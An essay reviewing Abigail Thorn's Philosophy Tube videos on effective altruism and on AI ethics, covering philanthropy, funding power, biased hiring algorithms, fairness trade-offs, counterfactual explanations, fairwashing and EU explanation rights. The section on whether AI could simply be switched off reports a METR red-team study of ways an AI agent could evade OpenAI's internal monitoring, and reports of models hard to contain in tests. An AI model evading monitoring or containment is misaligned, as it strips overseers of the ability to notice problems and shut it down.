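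It would also have been a better example than the Westerners who lead top-rated charities. GiveWell chooses those charities largely because strong trials support their programmes, so business clout should matter less there than almost anywhere else in the movement. Clout could still matter earlier, when someone decides which ideas deserve an expensive trial. The forum summary's author liked Thorn's point about clout and suggested that evaluators also use interviews and ethnography, which would at least let them hear from people like Kalulu.

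### Philanthropy as a shield

Crary (2026), in *This House Believes that Modern Philanthropy is a Tool for Reputation Laundering*, makes a historical comparison close to Thorn's. She says the Carnegie and Rockefeller foundations were built on extraction, and argues that effective altruism offers a milder version of the same service by treating giving as an investment, which lets wealthy people seek the highest return without asking how wealth became so unequal.

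Chappell replies that billionaires exist, so we should prefer that they spend their money well, and that we can encourage this while also trying to make the system more equal. He says critics who really think billionaire philanthropy does more harm than good should tell billionaires to give their money to the US Treasury, but he doubts many believe this would be better.

The Treasury example isn't quite fair. A commenter on Thorn's video wanted the rich to pay more tax because elected governments would then decide how to spend the money. One billionaire's voluntary gift to the Treasury would do very little to bring that about.

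Chappell's main point is right unless donations make reform less likely. In the earlier example, a donor who cures 1,000 people does more harm than good if the public's gratitude lowers the chance of the reform by more than one percentage point. Thorn's argument holds only if donations have roughly that kind of effect, and it is hard to know whether they do. Bankman-Fried's promises to give away billions probably made people trust him more while FTX was growing, but they didn't keep him out of prison after it failed.

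Chappell regards "moral cover" as a question about real-world effects, on which philosophers have no special expertise. He points out that attacks on effective altruism may also provide such cover by giving comfortable people an excuse to donate nothing.

### Who makes the decisions

Thorn spends two minutes of the video on democracy inside the movement. She draws on the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who argued in 2021 that a small and unrepresentative group should not decide which risks to humanity matter most. Even viewers who disliked much of the video praised this part. One viewer thought these were her best criticisms, and connected them to the effective altruists who had warned about crypto and to the lack of reform afterwards.

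Thorn suggests that the movement's desire for influence made it an easy target for Bankman-Fried. This is plausible, since he offered more money and political access than effective altruists had ever had. But he also fooled venture capital firms, which vet companies before investing, so a more democratic movement might have been fooled too. Protection for people who report misconduct would probably have helped more than voting, because the people who knew most about him had worked for him.

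The 80,000 Hours figures are better evidence for her concern. In 2020, leaders in the movement thought that about a tenth of its resources should go to broad work on the long-term future, such as improving how institutions make decisions, but this work received about 1%. Open Philanthropy didn't fund it, and 80,000 Hours knew of no other donor in the movement giving more than $1 million a year. One funder's choice therefore had more effect on funding than the leaders' shared opinion, on a cause quite close to systemic change.

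But donors' power doesn't always work as Thorn's title suggests. The same leaders wanted 9% of resources to go to global poverty. It was getting 30%, mainly because GiveWell attracts donors who won't fund the other causes. The world's poorest people would have received less of the money if the movement's leaders had controlled all of it.

Since FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures, the charity that housed many of the movement's projects, has begun turning them into separate organisations. The Centre for Effective Altruism has meanwhile taken over EA Funds, which makes grants in several cause areas. In 2025, Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million. Good Ventures is the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient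 Giving says it wants the field to depend less on any single funder, including itself.

Good Ventures still supplied about four-fifths of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, and the new commitment may make GiveWell more dependent on it this year. Cremer and Kemp wanted to change who decides where the money goes, but none of these changes gives a vote to ordinary members or the people the movement tries to help. The changes do reduce some of the risks that FTX exposed.

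Thorn applies the same criticism to the movement's ideas. *Some Reflections* quotes her as saying that MacAskill and Ord write a lot about progress and humanity's potential, but "almost nothing about who gets to define those concepts". She asks who counts as an expert, who decides what counts as evidence, and "whose vision of the future gets listened to".

The reviewer answered that most longtermists are trying to prevent catastrophes so that people with different visions of the future will still be able to debate them. Ord's long reflection is meant to leave the choice to humanity as a whole once it is safe. Another forum user listed further work on the problem, including attempts to interest AI researchers in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

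So "almost nothing" is unfair to Ord, but the long reflection only postpones Thorn's question. Someone still has to decide which dangers to deal with first, what to give up for safety, and when humanity is safe enough to start reflecting. The reviewer agreed that a small, odd elite should not have so much power over the future, and wished MacAskill had written a chapter about it.

Crary gives a more radical answer about what counts as evidence. She thinks we can't see many injustices from a neutral standpoint, and need the history and perspective of the people who suffer them. In her view, talk of doing the "most good" is therefore confused, and better measurement won't fix it. Chappell objects that if effective altruists can estimate the harm of human extinction, however roughly, Crary and her co-authors need to explain why nobody can estimate the harm of racism. His objection seems right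 to me about comparing harms, but people who have never experienced an injustice may still leave it out of the comparison.

Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, also proposes a remedy, which is to keep private money out of journalism, politics and education. Thorn does not propose any such programme.

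## What does Thorn say about AI?

Thorn only touches on AI in her effective altruism video. She complains that *What We Owe the Future* covers the danger from AI too thinly, and *Some Reflections* agrees, especially given how much AI matters to people who work on existential risk.

### Could we just turn it off?

According to a forum commenter's paraphrase, Thorn argues that a malicious AI won't spread uncontrolled through the internet, because complex programs need special hardware, which we can just turn off. The commenter found this argument shallow.

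The hardware point is partly right. The largest models run on racks of specialised chips, so a copy couldn't run on somebody's laptop. Every data centre also has an owner who pays its electricity bill. Many people who worry about AI think this is good news, because governments can count chips and inspect buildings much more easily than they can track software. But anyone with a credit card can rent this kind of hardware by the hour, and a program with stolen card details could do the same.

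The off switch is a weaker reassurance, because somebody has to notice a reason to use it. In October 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, by the evaluation group METR, described several ways an AI agent could avoid OpenAI's system for monitoring the agents working inside the company. A month later, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models that were hard to contain or control in internal tests.

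Neither report describes an AI spreading across the internet, so they don't refute Thorn. But they make it hard to assume that the owners of the hardware will know when to turn it off. Switching off a model that customers rely on also costs money, so managers will want strong evidence before doing so. Thorn usually notices this kind of commercial pressure.

### The video on ethical AI

Thorn returned to the subject in *Here's What Ethical AI Really Means*, a 55-minute video released on YouTube on 13 October 2023. It appears to be the video now called *AI is an Ethical Nightmare*. TheTVDB's episode list for *Philosophy Tube* (2019) has only one title about AI for that year, and *Guest Lecture*, a page from an introductory AI course that shows students the video under its newer name, also dates it to 2023.

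Thorn begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she describes as a digital consciousness that surpasses humanity and might decide to do away with us. She says people are putting a lot of money and anxiety into alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals and values people intend. She sets alignment aside because AGI "does not currently exist", but promises to come back to it. The published captions end at 11 minutes and 25 seconds, before she returns to the subject.

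Thorn's description of AGI makes worries about it sound stranger than they are. The term usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and such a system could be dangerous without being conscious.

Thorn prefers to discuss tools that people were already using in 2023, such as algorithms that assess parole hearings, job applications and credit scores. She considers two ways to make them ethical, which she calls "build it better" and "police it better".

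### Build it better

Thorn's main example is a recruitment tool that Amazon built to rate job applications from one to five. It learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and started marking women down. She dates the experiment to 2018, the year Reuters reported it, but Amazon started work in 2014 and had disbanded the team by early 2017. According to Reuters, recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, whereas Thorn's telling suggests that it handed out jobs by itself.

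Following a data scientist, Thorn divides an algorithmic decision into prediction and allocation. Rating a résumé five out of five is a prediction, and giving the applicant a job because of that rating is an allocation. More data, and more diverse data, could help if a prediction is inaccurate. If an allocation is unfair, programmers can constrain it, and Thorn jokes that ethical AI then takes one line of code, "if evil, then don't". A constraint could require, for example, that women get 30% of the jobs if they send 30% of the applications.

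More data would not necessarily have fixed Amazon's tool. If a company has favoured men for ten years, a model trained on another ten years of its records will learn the same preference more firmly. The company would need a better measure of who is good at the job, and it may not have one, because it never saw how the women it rejected would have performed.

### The scholarship dilemma

Thorn then gives a case in which the prediction is accurate. To avoid wasting money, a university wants an AI to award scholarships to the students most likely to reach a certain grade level. Students of colour drop out more often there because of racism among the faculty, a lack of affordable housing and harassment by campus police. Race therefore helps predict who will drop out, even though the students aren't to blame.

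The only figure Thorn gives is a 30% share for students of colour. Suppose there are 100 scholarships, that 90% of white students and 80% of students of colour would complete their degrees, and that the AI has no other information to distinguish applicants. The completion rates are invented.

All awards to white students: 100 × 90% = 90 completions

30 awards to students of colour: (70 × 90%) + (30 × 80%) = 63 + 24 = 87 completions

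The 30% rule therefore results in three fewer completions. If each scholarship is worth £10,000, the university spends £1 million either way, and the cost per completion rises from about £11,100 to £11,500.

An engineer can work out these numbers but can't tell the university whether three completions are too many to give up. Someone who thinks the university owes something to students it has treated badly will probably accept the loss, but someone who thinks the fund exists to produce as many graduates as possible won't. Thorn would choose the fairer allocation, but says that "now we're not talking about technology, we're talking about political philosophy", and people disagree about what kind of society they want.

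Telling the AI to ignore race doesn't avoid the choice. If 30% of applicants are students of colour and the AI has no other information, it can only pick at random, which produces 87 completions on average, the same as the quota. With real applicants, deleting race from the data may change very little, because postcodes and school names carry much of the same information.

"Fair" is also ambiguous. The quota gives each group its share of the awards, but 30 awards go to students with an 80% chance of finishing instead of white students with a 90% chance. People who think fairness means treating students with equal prospects equally will object. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2016 that when the underlying rates differ between groups, a risk score generally can't meet several common definitions of fairness at once.

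Thorn is right, then, that someone has to make a political choice, but engineering affects how many completions the university loses by meeting the quota. If the AI had better information and could find 30 students of colour with a 90% chance of finishing, the university wouldn't lose any.

The university could also deal with the reasons students leave. If better housing raised the completion rate among students of colour to 85%, the quota would produce 88.5 completions, halving the number of completions lost to the quota. Thorn lists these reasons herself but then treats the dropout rate as fixed. This omission is odd because she criticised MrBeast for not asking how to change the world.

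Her other example is an image search for "CEO". She asks whether Google should show mostly men, which would be accurate but might reinforce sexism, or the world we want to live in, which she says is one where "CEOs of all genders are guillotined for their crimes". Accuracy and fairness were less opposed in this case than she suggests. A 2015 study by Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson found that women made up 11% of the people in Google's top results for the word, when 27% of American chief executives were women, so raising women's share of the results to 27% would have made them more accurate.

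### Police it better

Thorn says no AI will be perfect, so people need options when one goes wrong. She cites the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who compares receiving an unfavorable decision from an AI to being in a Kafka novel. In *The Trial*, the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him what he did. A job applicant rejected without feedback is in a milder version of the same position, because she doesn't know how to improve her résumé. Vredenburgh also thinks secrecy will undermine trust in institutions that use AI, which would be especially serious for a court. She proposes a right to an explanation for anyone whose life an AI's decision affects.

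But an explanation could be a general description of how a company's model works, the published code, or an account of what happened in one person's case. Thorn thinks the most helpful kind is usually a counterfactual explanation, which tells you what you could have done differently to get the result you wanted. Her example is an applicant who would have got the job if they had spelled the company's name correctly.

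The counterfactual has to be true, and Thorn asks how a company could prove that the correct spelling would have made the difference. Many AI systems are black boxes, so complicated that even their makers can't follow how they reach an output. One answer is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the original. She compares this to police hiring actors to re-enact a crime, and to the old lady in the nursery rhyme who swallowed a spider to catch a fly.

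To check a single application, the company can simply correct the spelling, rerun the same model and see whether the result changes. It doesn't need to understand the model to do this. The applicant can't run this check because she has no access to the model.

Even a true counterfactual can mislead. Suppose an applicant needs 70 points and gets 66, after the model has taken off five points for a spelling mistake and six for being a woman. Correcting the spelling would raise her score to 71, and being a man would raise it to 72. The company can truthfully tell her about the spelling and leave out the penalty for being a woman. She will fix her résumé and never learn that she had grounds for a discrimination claim.

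### Fairwashing

Thorn also raises the more alarming possibility that a company could use the surrogate model to deceive people. It could put what she calls "the racism machine" in charge of recruitment and build the surrogate to generate respectable reasons for the machine's decisions. A rejected candidate who used their right to an explanation would get a false one, and would probably lack the time or expertise to prove it was false.

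This is fairwashing, a term from a 2019 paper by Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues, who showed how to do it. Their method, LaundryML, searches simple sets of if-then rules for one that agrees closely with a black-box model but looks fairer. They tested it on models trained on two standard datasets, one about income and one about criminal reoffending, and found such a set for each.

A surrogate can be mostly accurate and still hide discrimination. Suppose, for example, that 100 white candidates and 100 candidates of colour apply for jobs.

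| | White candidates offered jobs | Candidates of colour offered jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The company's real model | 60 | 40 |
| The surrogate | 50 | 50 |

The surrogate turns ten white candidates' offers into rejections and ten rejections of candidates of colour into offers, which removes the 20-point gap from its results. The company can still say that its explanation is 90% accurate, because the surrogate gives the same answer as the real model for the other 180 people.

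Thorn tells the story as if the researchers had deliberately built a racist AI. In fact they trained fairly ordinary models, and the unfairness came from the data. That makes the problem worse, because a company could end up with a biased model by accident and only become dishonest when asked about it.

The paper shows that fairwashing is possible, but not that companies do it. The trick works much better on a rejected candidate than on an auditor. In the example, anyone with access to the company's hiring records could count the offers and find 60 against 40 without opening either model. Each candidate sees only one decision, so a right to an explanation needs outside inspection to back it up.

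### What EU law requires

Thorn says the right to an explanation is already a legal right in places like the EU. When the video came out, the law was less settled than she made it sound. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but it mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its non-binding preamble. Lawyers had argued for years about how much companies had to reveal.

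The EU's Court of Justice answered much of this in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that people in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Sending them a complicated formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to tell them how far the result would have changed with different data. This is close to the counterfactual explanation Thorn recommends.

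If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see. This partly addresses fairwashing, because someone with legal authority can check the company's account, though few people will go to court over a phone contract.

The data protection rules mainly cover decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement, so an employer may escape them if a manager really considers each application. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that significantly affects them relies on certain high-risk systems, even if a human makes the final decision. These include many systems used in hiring and credit scoring. This right and most of the rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In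 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2027 in some cases and August 2028 in others.

### Her other videos

Thorn had earlier taken a different approach to AI in *Transhumanism* (April 2022, according to TheTVDB), which one viewer summarised as arguing that technology does nothing to correct the contradictions of capitalism. She doesn't seem to have made another video about AI since 2023. None of the titles that TheTVDB lists for 2024, up to October, is about it, and neither are any of the 2025 videos that Episode Calendar's *Philosophy Tube* lists up to November. In two of the 2025 videos, she returns to a subject from her argument with MacAskill, asking whether falling birth rates are worth worrying about and why the thought of having children frightens her.
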